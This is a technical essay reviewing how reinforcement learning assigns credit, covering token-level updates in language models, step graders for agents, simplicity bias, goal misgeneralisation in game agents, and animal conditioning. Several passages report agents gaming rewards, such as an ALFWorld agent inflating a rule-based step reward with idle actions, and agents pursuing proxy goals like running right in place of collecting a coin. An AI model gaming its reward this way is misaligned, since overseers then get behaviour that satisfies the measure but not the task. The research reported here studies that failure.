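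A useless step can also be strengthened because it depends on the same internal part of the model as a useful one. Suppose the model writes in a tutorial style in 40% of its attempts, and that this style leads it to check its conditions carefully and to comment every line. It passes 50% of the time in this style and 20% otherwise. A logit that controls the style gets an average push of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.072, so the comments become more common along with the checks. More samples won't change this, because the style does raise the reward. If the network can also vary the comments within the style, the separate logit for them gets an average push of zero, so training neither favours the comments themselves nor removes them.

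### Equal credit produces unequal change

As in imitation training, the push on a sampled token's own logit is proportional to 1 minus its probability. With equal advantages, a token at 0.10 therefore gets 90 times the push of one at 0.99. The effect on the token's probability follows a different pattern. For a choice between two tokens, an advantage of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the approximate changes are:

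| Probability of the sampled token | Push on its logit | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 points |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.16 points |
| 33% | 0.67 | 0.30 points |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 points |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0002 points |

The rarest token gets the largest push, but the probability of a token rises by the most percentage points when it starts at about one third. A token that the model was almost certain to write hardly changes by either measure.

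Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, show that the factor of 1 minus a token's probability affects the token's gradient in every layer of the network. If each layer stretches or shrinks a signal only within fixed limits, as they assume, the size of the gradient at any layer lies between two bounds that are both proportional to this factor. The bounds could be far apart in a deep network, but the gradients measured in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, as it learned to solve knights-and-knaves logic puzzles, were roughly proportional to the factor.

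Large gradients from unlikely tokens also change the probabilities of likely ones, because tokens share parameters. Yang and colleagues sorted the tokens in a batch into four bands by probability and compared updates that used different bands. Updating on only the tokens below 25% changed probabilities in almost the same pattern as updating on all tokens. The probabilities of tokens above 75% even changed more when the update excluded those tokens than when it used only them.

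After an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a positive advantage and a prior probability above 75% had become more probable. Being part of a rewarded answer therefore did not guarantee that these tokens were reinforced. Whether they became more or less probable depended largely on the rarer tokens around them. The measurement covers only single updates, so it provides little evidence of how the probabilities of such tokens change over hundreds of updates.

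### Uncertain positions and rare tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measure how uncertain a model is at each position in its answer using the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is the sum of −p log p over all possible tokens. In more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's answers to competition maths problems, entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the positions and above 0.672 at only a fifth.

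Words such as "however", "suppose" and "because" often appear at the uncertain positions, where the reasoning can take a new direction. Wang and colleagues call these positions forks. Tokens at the most certain positions mostly complete a word, a formula or a piece of code.

They then trained models with DAPO but applied the update only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with updating on all tokens, Qwen3-8B did about as well, Qwen3-14B scored 5.21 points higher on AIME 2024 and 4.79 higher on AIME 2025, and Qwen3-32B scored 7.71 and 11.04 points higher. Training on only the other 80% gave much worse results. In a run with the 14B model, about 87% of the high-entropy positions at the end of training were the same as the base model's, so training mainly changed the model's choices at positions where it had already been undecided.

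Yang and colleagues seem to recommend the reverse, since they reduce the influence of rare tokens. One of their methods multiplies each token's advantage by αp + 1 − α, where p is the token's probability and α is a setting between 0 and 1. The other updates on the rare tokens first, then the common ones. On the logic puzzles, the first method improved the GRPO result of a 3-billion-parameter model by 35.9%, the second by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%.

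Both papers find that a minority of tokens accounts for most of what training does. But they select the minority differently, because entropy belongs to a position and probability belongs to the token that the model happened to sample there. Three cases, with a cut-off of 0.672 for entropy and α = 0.5, show where the two methods part:

| Sampled token | Probability | Entropy | Weight in Wang and colleagues' method | Weight in Yang and colleagues' method |
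|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equally likely words | 10% | 2.30 | 100% | 55% |
| A slip, where the usual word has 90% and ten others have 1% each | 1% | 0.56 | 0% | 51% |
| The usual word at the same position | 90% | 0.56 | 0% | 95% |

The methods conflict over the fork, which Wang and colleagues keep at full weight, and over the usual word, whose gradient Yang and colleagues consider essential. They agree about the slip, a rare token at an otherwise predictable position. Such tokens may therefore be the harmful ones, and an experiment that removed only those tokens could test this. The two sets of results come from different tasks, algorithms and model sizes, so they neither confirm nor refute each other.

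### Moving credit between searches

To test whether the placement of credit matters, an experiment should keep the outcome reward the same and change only which steps receive additional credit. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this with search agents in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, training Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times. The outcome reward was the F1 score of the final answer, which measures its overlap with the reference answer. In some conditions, the tokens of each search query also received credit for what the search found. One version measured how much of the required evidence was new, and the other checked whether the retrieved text contained the answer.

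In a control condition, the researchers shuffled these credits among attempts at the same question. A second search could only receive the credit of another second search, for example. The amounts stayed the same, but a search that had found something useful could get the credit of one that had found nothing. Average F1 over seven sets of test questions was as follows:

| Training | Credit for evidence | Credit for finding the answer text |
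|---|---|---|
| Credit stays with the search that earned it | 54.34 | 53.51 |
| Credit shuffled among attempts | 52.22 | 50.39 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 51.25 | 51.25 |

Shuffling lowered the score by 2.12 and 3.12 points. With credit based on the answer text, the agent did worse after shuffling than with no additional credit. The loss was larger on questions that need several pieces of evidence (3.73 and 4.75 points) than on simpler ones (0.39 and 1.35).

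The shuffled evidence credit still did about a point better than the outcome reward alone, so some of its benefit doesn't depend on reaching the right search. Some searches also kept their own credit by chance, which would make the measured difference too small. But the scores come from each condition's final checkpoint, and repeated training runs might have varied by a point or so. The shuffle also didn't move credit from early to late searches within an attempt, so the experiment shows that it matters which of several comparable searches gets the credit, but not how much timing matters.

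On 1,200 held-out questions, the agent trained with evidence credit found none of the required evidence in 551 cases and all of it in 167, compared with 616 and 142 for the agent trained on outcomes only. But when the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally good. The additional credit had gone only to the search queries, and the agent became better at searching but not clearly better at using what it found.

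### Grading each step

The most direct remedy for a shared advantage is to grade every step. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an existing model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. They asked it whether each step of an attempt had made progress, standardised the probabilities within each task, and added them to the GRPO advantage.

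They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. An attempt can take up to 50 steps. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of the 16 tasks, so only the step grades gave information about how to do those tasks. After 150 rounds, the model trained with plain GRPO completed 66.3% of tasks in familiar rooms and 63.7% in new ones. The model trained with step grades completed 90.0% and 92.9%. Each result is an average over three training runs.

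As a control, Fan and colleagues replaced the grading model with a simple rule. A step got 0 if it had no effect, was invalid, or repeated an earlier step with the same result. Every other step got 1. The outcome reward and the training games stayed the same. After 60 rounds, the success rates were:

| Training | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| GRPO with credit from the rule | 11.4% | 5.2% |
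| GRPO with credit from the grading model | 72.1% | 82.9% |

The rule quickly reduced the number of actions that had no effect. But the agent began to look around, check its inventory and examine objects more often. These actions receive a 1 because the game responds to them, although they do nothing for the task. The success rate rose at first and then fell, ending not far above the untrained model's 7.6% in familiar rooms and 4.8% in new ones. Each row of the table comes from a single run, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but the loss is more convincing because the agent did more of exactly what the rule rewarded.

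A step grader therefore adds a second signal, at every step, that a policy can satisfy without making progress. The answer-text credit in Huang and colleagues' study has the same weakness, because the right words can appear in an irrelevant passage. The grading model in ALFWorld was exploited less than the rule. It gave idle looking a low score, and such actions nearly disappeared. But it was used with only a small policy for a limited time, and a more capable policy might find steps that the grader mistakes for progress.

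Sensible grades can still teach the wrong behaviour if the algorithm compares them with the wrong baseline. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the untrained agent often bought the wrong product, so the grading model gave purchases an average of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all steps. When Fan and colleagues compared every step with the overall average, the agent learned to browse more and buy less, although it could succeed only by buying. They solved this by comparing purchases with purchases and searches with searches. The grades then helped the agent choose among products, while the choice between browsing and buying depended on the outcome reward.

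Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their way of assigning credit, unlike potential-based shaping, can change which policy training produces. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, Tian, Tang and Wu (2026) avoid some of this risk by using step rewards that add up to the final score. In their task, a model writes a program that draws a given picture, sees the result and then revises it. The reward for the first step is the draft's score, and the reward for the second is the improvement in score. Each step's credit also includes any later reward, so the draft gets credit for the final score and the revision only for the improvement.

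How credit is divided between the steps still matters. Suppose one attempt improves a draft from 0.5 to 0.7 and another improves a draft from 0.1 to 0.7. If the first step got credit only for the later improvement, the worse draft would earn 0.6 and the better one 0.2, so training would favour bad drafts. Under Tian and colleagues' rule, both drafts earn 0.7. The method depends on a checker that can score unfinished work as reliably as the final result. This is possible for a picture, because the program can draw it at either stage, but usually not for a half-completed household task.

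## Why do some features of a rewarded situation come to control behaviour and others not?

Training that strengthens a step also ties the step to features of the situation in which the policy took it. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, the agent's successful moves could have come to depend on the coin, on the wall behind it or simply on the direction. All three predicted the reward perfectly, so the reward couldn't determine which one the agent would use. (For a language model, the features of a situation also include the wording of the prompt and any intention it expresses.)

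Salience is one factor that can determine which features control behaviour. For a network, a feature's salience is how early and easily the network learns it, while its predictiveness is how often it indicates the right answer. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a network that has to tell white swans from bears. Colour is easier to learn than shape but fails on polar bears, while shape is almost always right.

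### Why a network learns some features before others

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the order of learning in deep linear networks. These networks have several layers, but each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The analysis breaks a task into pairs, each made up of an input pattern and the output pattern that goes with it. Let s be the strength of the correlation within a pair, and u the strength of the connection that the network has learned for it. In the simplest case,

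du/dt = 2u(s − u) / τ

The factor s − u is the part of the correlation that the network has not yet learned, and τ sets the unit of time. The factor u appears because the network multiplies the weights of its two layers. While the weights in one layer are close to zero, changing the weights in the other has little effect. Each connection therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s.

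The time this takes is roughly inversely proportional to the correlation, s. If two connections both start at a strength of 0.001, the one with a correlation of 1 reaches half its final strength after 3.5τ, and the one with a correlation of 0.5 after 6.2τ.

The equation explains why a network learns some features later than others, but not why it might never learn some at all. It assumes that the input patterns are uncorrelated, so each has its own share of the error, and learning one doesn't reduce the error for the others. Two features that always occur together share the same error, so learning one leaves less error from which to learn the other.

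### How one feature can starve another

Suppose a model has to output +1 or −1. Its inputs are a large feature, which is +3 or −3, and a small feature, which is +1 or −1. Both always have the same sign as the right answer. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at zero.

Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight at a rate equal to the size of its feature times the remaining error. The weight of the large feature therefore grows three times as fast, and each unit of that weight also moves the output three times as far, so the large feature contributes nine times as much to the output as the small one throughout training. When the output is correct, the error is zero and both weights stop changing.

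| Training | Contribution of the large feature | Contribution of the small feature |
|---|---|---|
| Small feature only | – | 100% |
| Both features, one weight each | 90% | 10% |
| Both features, two weights in series each | 99.3% | 0.7% |

If trained on its own, the small feature would have come to control the whole output. It predicts the answer as well as the large feature does, but when the two are trained together it controls only a tenth of the output, because the error used to update its weight disappears ten times as fast. If the features later disagree, the large one determines the answer.

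In the last row, each feature has its own path with two weights in series, as in the deep linear network, and the product of the two weights starts at 0.001. Each feature's growth is now also proportional to its current strength, so an early lead compounds.

Training with rewards gives the same 9:1 ratio in the version where each feature has one weight. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the weighted sum of the features sets its preference between them. The average gradient for each weight is then the size of its feature times p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the rewarded action. As the policy becomes reliable, p(1 − p) approaches zero for both weights, so the small feature stops gaining influence.

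*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a related effect of frequency, in which a feature that occurs in most examples of a class slows the learning of one that occurs in few. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the term a more general definition. One feature starves another if making it stronger lowers the trained network's response to the other. In the worked example, increasing the large feature from 3 to 5 would reduce the small feature's contribution from 10% to about 4%. (Animals show comparable effects, which psychologists call overshadowing and blocking.)

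Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs between two features of unequal strength when the training examples couple them. The proof covers networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their parameters, trained with cross-entropy loss to sort examples into two classes. A feature's strength here combines how easy it is to learn with how well it predicts the class, so the theorem doesn't distinguish their effects.

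They also show the effect in a small nonlinear network that classifies points on a plane. When only a curved boundary could separate the classes, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position of the points. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could separate the classes, though only by a narrow margin, the network ignored vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not change this.

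The network used both positions again when the researchers replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This supports the explanation, because the new penalty limits how far the stronger feature can drive the output and so leaves some error for the weaker one to reduce. Starvation can also be useful if the dominant feature remains reliable after training, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from fitting noise.

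### When the easier feature predicts less well

The worked example treats both features as perfect predictors. Researchers have to vary predictiveness and ease separately to measure how much a network favours an easier feature over a more predictive one.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained a network on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string contained an easy feature that a single layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard one that requires combining several digits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature was uninformative, the network learned to rely on the hard one. But when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on the easy one, even though the hard one would have given more correct answers.

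They also trained image classifiers on coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers of one network, shape was harder to read out than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the trained network represented shape better than texture. The researchers had also measured how well a simple classifier could read each feature from the untrained network's activity. It read colour best, then shape, then texture, which matches the order found after training.

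Shah and colleagues counted a feature as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph below it. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the image. The trained networks relied only on the digits. Shuffling the digits among images reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference. Neither combining the answers of several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs removed this bias.

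Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied ease by changing a feature's scale. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, which shows how much reliance on the easier feature predictiveness alone would justify. The three studies tested conflicts of different kinds:

| Study | What made a feature easy | Accuracy of the easy feature | Accuracy of the hard feature | Result |
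|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen | One layer can extract it | 80% | 90% | The network relied mainly on the easy feature |
| Shah and colleagues | A straight boundary is enough | 95% | 100% | The network relied only on the easy feature |
| Hermann and colleagues | Its scale is 64 times as large | 85% | 90% | The network relied on the easy feature more than the best classifier does |

Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks, unlike in the worked example, because their features were noisy and sometimes disagreed. With such features, a single weighting gives the lowest error, and a linear network reaches it with enough training, whatever the features' scale. In the worked example the features never disagree, so many weightings give zero error, and the features' scale determines which one the network learns. Nonlinear networks showed the bias even with noisy features,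 and adding layers increased it.

They also derive a rule for wide networks with one nonlinear layer. Each feature gets a score, which is its scale times the distance between its class averages (measured in units of its noise), and the network is more sensitive to the feature with the higher score. By this rule, a feature that is right 80% of the time has more influence than one that is right 90% of the time if its scale is more than about 1.5 times as large. The derivation uses several approximations, so it is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

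The same researchers used more realistic images to train a network to classify birds against backgrounds of land or water. The network became more sensitive to the background than was justified by how well the background predicted the type of bird. When the researchers cropped or removed parts of the background, or took away its colour, accuracy improved on birds shown against the "wrong" background. This is stronger evidence than the original preference, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the network's behaviour changed with it.

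All these studies leave open what counts as a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work used partly artificial data because there was no general definition, and they give one for networks with a single hidden layer. Scale, ease of extraction and the number of straight pieces in a boundary are different properties that could rank the same two features differently, and no experiment described here tests them against one another.

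### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, reliance on the wrong feature can look like pursuit of the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for an agent that remains competent in a new situation but behaves as if pursuing something other than the reward. The standard example is the CoinRun agent, which trained with PPO on 100,000 generated levels. It still avoided enemies and obstacles on its way past the coin.

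Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. When that share was only 2%, the agent missed the coin much less often, and higher shares reduced the misses further. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so they also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so it may have learned a little about the coin, as the worked example would suggest.

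Varying the coin's position can help even if the variation is confined to part of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. The agent trained this way collected coins throughout the level in the test.

The worked example suggests why a few exceptions can have a large effect. Suppose the large feature now has the wrong sign in 2% of cases. Only the small feature gives zero error, and the model eventually relies on it alone, but this correction takes about 140 times as long as learning the original mixture. A game-playing agent is far more complicated, but it has a similar source of correction. Once it reliably completes the ordinary levels, their advantages are close to zero, and the exceptional levels supply most of the update.

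The number of exceptions needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go there even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The agent's performance improved as the region grew, but it kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. Perhaps this remained a good strategy because it brought the agent close to the cheese.

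In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

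Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn than opening chests because it happened more often and still predicted the reward. The two goals also earned similar rewards in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar maze, explains that most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish the goals. In those levels, an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them somewhat too early but still opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it takes long detours to collect keys and opens the chests later, so its reward falls.

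Two parts of the same agent can depend on different features. PPO trains a policy together with a critic, and in the CoinRun agent the two shared most of their visual processing. The critic predicted the highest reward next to the end wall, and adding or removing a coin made no clear difference to its predictions. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it. The critic had apparently learned to predict reward from the wall, while the policy had learned to go right, although both features had predicted the reward equally well during training.

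### An agent that kept returning to an unrewarded ball

In those experiments, the feature that gained control had predicted the reward during training. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a feature can influence behaviour without any reward of its own. They trained agents on versions of the video game Pong, including one with a second ball that earned no reward.

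The researchers measured attention with saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a network's output, and added up the contributions of each object's pixels. Despite their name, these maps don't measure how easy a feature was to learn. By the end of training, the agents attended mostly to the rewarded ball but continued to attend to the unrewarded one.

Saliency maps can be misleading, so the researchers also tested behaviour. In each of 100 trials, 20 trained agents could reach one of the two balls but not both. They usually went for the rewarded ball but sometimes went for the other, and swapping the balls' colours did not change the pattern. When another group trained in a version that also rewarded hitting the second ball, attention and choices both shifted towards that ball.

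The leftover interest in the second ball may arise because the balls look alike, so learning to track one also helps the network track the other. Early in training, the agents' attention hardly distinguished similar objects. Another possible reason is that chasing the second ball doesn't make the agent miss the rewarded one, so the reward doesn't discourage it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

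The same study included a simulated arm that had to press one of four buttons. When the buttons stayed in place, the agent could rely on its sense of the arm's position and the instruction on a screen, without looking at the buttons. Moving the buttons by up to 10 centimetres during training removed this redundancy, and agents attended to them significantly more. It also made the task much harder, and these agents scored −4.5 on average instead of 76.4.

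### Salience depends on the learner

How easily a feature comes to control behaviour depends partly on the learning algorithm. Beylier and colleagues used four algorithms to train agents on the game Breakout, in which the player uses a ball to destroy bricks. All the agents had the same network architecture and received the same rewards. Agents trained with three of the algorithms, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO, reached similar final scores of about 400. Yet the QR-DQN agents directed about 60% of their attention to the bricks, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the A2C and PPO agents played as well as before.

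Part of the difference comes from how QR-DQN learns. It stores past experiences and trains on them repeatedly, and the researchers found that this directs attention towards the bricks.

A network's architecture also affects which features it learns easily. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analysed networks that send information from several kinds of input to several kinds of output. A layer that takes part in many of these routes learns faster because it receives updates from all of them. In one simulation with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, the shared middle layer took part in 28 trained routes, while each input or output layer took part in four. The network also learned to handle combinations of input and output it had never seen. A feature that is useful for many tasks can therefore be easier to learn than an equally predictive feature that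 is useful for only one.

Pretraining should have a similar effect, since a network that has already learned to extract a feature only needs to connect it to the rewarded behaviour. This is probably important for language models, which have already learned a very large number of features when reinforcement learning begins. The experiments described here used image classifiers, small networks and game-playing agents, so their results suggest what to look for in a language model but do not show how strongly salience affects one.

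Salience can also become a circular explanation. If an agent runs to the right and a researcher concludes that the direction of movement must have been the more salient feature, the conclusion only restates the result. Langosco and colleagues say that moving right appears to be easier to learn than moving to the coin, but they didn't measure this before training. Hermann and Lampinen avoid the problem by measuring how readable each feature was in the untrained network and then comparing this with what the network learned.

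Their ranking also agrees with a result from a different kind of learner. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour outweighed shape again. The experiment tested only one pair of objects and used a different network, but the ranking was made before the experiment.

Measuring salience in advance is still difficult. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tests a measure of how available a feature is to an image classifier. The measure rose when the feature became more predictive, so it did not isolate ease of learning. It also failed to detect a misleading feature that the network learned after another feature. A feature that scores low before training may therefore still influence the classifier afterwards.

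## Why do equal rewards teach animals and people unequal amounts?

In the 1890s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside. A cat could open the door by, for example, pulling a loop of string. The cats first escaped by accident, and over repeated trials they got out faster. Thorndike generalised such results into the law of effect, which he set out in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). According to this law, if an action brings satisfaction, the animal connects it more firmly with the situation and becomes more likely to repeat it there, and greater satisfaction strengthens the connection more.

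Under this law, two equal rewards should have equal effects, but Thorndike added the condition "other things being equal". Later experiments found many factors that affect learning and usually aren't equal.

### Learning from surprise

One factor is what the animal already expects. *The role of prospective contingency in the control of behavior* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2024) describes a classic experiment by Robert Rescorla in which all the animals received the same number of pairings of a cue with a shock. Some also received shocks without the cue, so that a shock was equally likely with or without it. Those animals did not come to fear the cue.

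In 1972, Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains this:

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome, and ΔV is how much it changes after one pairing. α is the cue's salience, β is the learning rate for the outcome, and λ is the size of the reward (or shock). ΣV is the total prediction from all the cues present, including the cage. In Rescorla's experiment, the extra shocks made the cage a good predictor, so little of the shock remained for the cue to predict.

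The term in brackets resembles an advantage, because it compares the reward with an expectation. The rule therefore gives equal rewards unequal effects whenever expectations or saliences differ. For example, take two cues with saliences of 0.4 and 0.1 that always appear together before a reward of 1, and set β to 1:

| Pairings so far | Strong cue | Weak cue | Reward not yet predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
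| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Many | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

The weak cue would eventually have reached 1 if trained alone. Psychologists call this shortfall overshadowing. The same arithmetic applies to gradient starvation in a linear model, where features of sizes 2 and 1 would also end up with shares of 0.8 and 0.2.

Blocking depends on the order of training. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats to press a lever for food and measured how much their pressing slowed when a cue warned of a shock. One group had 16 pairings of a noise with a shock, then 8 pairings of the noise and a light together with the same shock. Another group had only the 8 combined pairings. When Kamin presented the light alone, the second group almost stopped pressing, while the first hardly slowed down, even though both groups had experienced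 the light with the shock equally often.

Under the rule, ten pairings with the strong cue alone bring its association to 0.994. If the weak cue then joins it, only 0.006 of the reward remains to be predicted, and the weak cue ends with about 0.001 instead of 0.2. Blocking can also outweigh salience. If the weak cue is trained alone for 30 pairings before the strong cue joins it, the strong cue ends with about 0.03 instead of 0.8.

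A reward can even weaken the associations of the cues that precede it, an effect called overexpectation. If an animal learns about two cues separately, each may come to predict a reward of 1. When the cues appear together, they predict a reward of 2, so a reward of 1 is less than predicted and both associations weaken.

These results support the rule but do not prove it. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) reproduce blocking and overexpectation in simulations of a quite different model, in which animals look back from a reward to its possible causes. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* favours an account based on timing, and objects that Rescorla–Wagner models predict the strength of an association rather than behaviour. Without a formula linking the two, experimenters can test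 which cue should gain more strength, but not how much more an animal should respond to it.

### Do reliable or uncertain cues attract learning?

The Rescorla–Wagner rule keeps each cue's salience fixed, but two later theories let it change with experience, in opposite directions. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals pay more attention to cues that have predicted outcomes well. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that animals learn more about cues whose consequences are still uncertain. In their theory, a cue's salience depends on how surprising the outcome was the last time the cue appeared, so a perfectly reliable cue eventually loses almost all its salience.

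*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, which applies learning theory to behavioural therapy, describes a way to tell Mackintosh's theory from Pearce and Hall's. Experimenters train one cue with a reliable reward and another with an uncertain one, then give both a new meaning. Mackintosh's theory predicts faster new learning about the reliable cue, while Pearce and Hall's predicts slower learning about it.

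Each theory has evidence in its favour. *Why Shared Attention Vectors Fail* (Dome, 2026) cites many eye-tracking studies in which people looked more at predictive cues, as Mackintosh's theory predicts. But Hall and Pearce found that rats which had learned that a tone signalled a weak shock were slow to learn that it now signalled a strong one. Some models combine both mechanisms. Perhaps animals attend to reliable cues when deciding what to do and to uncertain cues when they still have something to learn.

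Dome examines a weakness in models that implement Mackintosh's idea by gradient descent. These models give each cue a single salience, which rises if more attention to the cue would reduce the error. When there are several outcomes and a cue predicts only one of them, that outcome pushes the cue's salience up while the others push it down, so it can drop to zero. In a simulation with four cues and three outcomes, all four saliences dropped to zero. A model with a separate salience for each pair of cue and outcome kept 8 of the 12 above zero. The simulations used only artificial data, but they show why it may be a mistake to call a cue salient without specifying the outcome.

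### Some pairings are easier to learn than others

John Garcia and Robert Koelling had already found evidence of such pairings in 1966. Their rats drank flavoured water from a spout that produced a flash and a click at each lick. Some rats then received shocks, and others became ill from radiation or a toxin. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the flash and click, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

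The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce this result, whatever saliences the cues have. If two cues start without any association, their gains are proportional to their saliences, because the learning rate β for the outcome cancels. A cue that gains more from illness must therefore also gain more from shock. Martin Seligman later used the term preparedness for an animal's tendency to learn some associations more easily than others.

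The effect of a reward also depends on the action it follows. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner who trained animals for commercial shows, described their training failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). They rewarded a raccoon with food for putting coins in a box. This mostly worked with one coin, but with two the raccoon spent long periods rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a bank began to drop them on the way and push them around with their snouts. These habits grew stronger over weeks of training, even though they delayed the food. The Brelands noted that the habits resembled how each species handles food.

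### Rewards that come late or by chance

A delay between an action and its reward also weakens learning. In an experiment that Robert Grice published in 1948, rats quickly learned which of two paths, one black and one white, led to food when the food came at once. With a delay of ten seconds, some failed to learn in more than a thousand trials. But the effect of a delay depends on what the animal has to associate. Rats can learn to avoid a taste even if they become ill an hour after tasting it.

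If closeness in time matters most, a reward should strengthen even actions that did nothing to produce it. In 1948, Skinner gave eight hungry pigeons food at fixed intervals regardless of what they did. Six developed a distinctive habit, such as turning in circles or thrusting the head into a corner of the cage. Skinner explained this as accidental reinforcement, in which the food strengthened whatever the bird was doing at the time and so made the bird more likely to be doing the same thing when food next came.

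John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and in 1971 published a detailed record of the birds' behaviour between feedings. Activities such as turning occurred mostly early in the interval, and most birds pecked as the next feeding approached. Accidental pairing with food is a poor explanation for the pecking, because early in training the birds usually had their heads in the food opening when food arrived and were seldom pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that regular food brings out behaviour that pigeons tend to show anyway when they expect to be fed.

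In this reinterpretation, an uninformative reward mostly strengthens existing tendencies. Shao and colleagues found a similar effect with random rewards, though they propose clipping as the cause.

### Fewer rewards, further apart

Most theories of conditioning count pairings, so they imply that an animal learns more in an hour that contains more of them. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this with thirsty mice. A short tone preceded a drop of sugar water, and the researchers counted how many pairings it took before the mice began to lick in response to the tone. Only the time between trials differed:

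| Time between trials | Pairings needed | Time × pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The effect of each reward was roughly proportional to the time between rewards when that time was between 30 and 600 seconds. Mice that got ten times as many rewards in the same period did not learn any sooner. The proportionality did not hold when rewards were an hour apart, where it would have predicted learning after 1.3 pairings. Learning to freeze in response to a tone that signalled a shock followed the same rule, taking a third as many pairings when the interval was three times as long.

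Mice given widely spaced rewards also get fewer per day, which could make each reward more noticeable or give the mice more nights to consolidate what they had learned. Burke and colleagues therefore gave another group only six trials a day but kept them 60 seconds apart. These mice learned as slowly as the original 60-second group, even when they spent another 55 minutes in the apparatus afterwards. Adding other tones between widely spaced trials made no difference, and adding two helpings of chocolate milk had only a small effect. The mice given chocolate milk needed 12 pairings, whereas the rule predicted 26.8 if all rewards counted equally and 8.5 if only sugar water counted.

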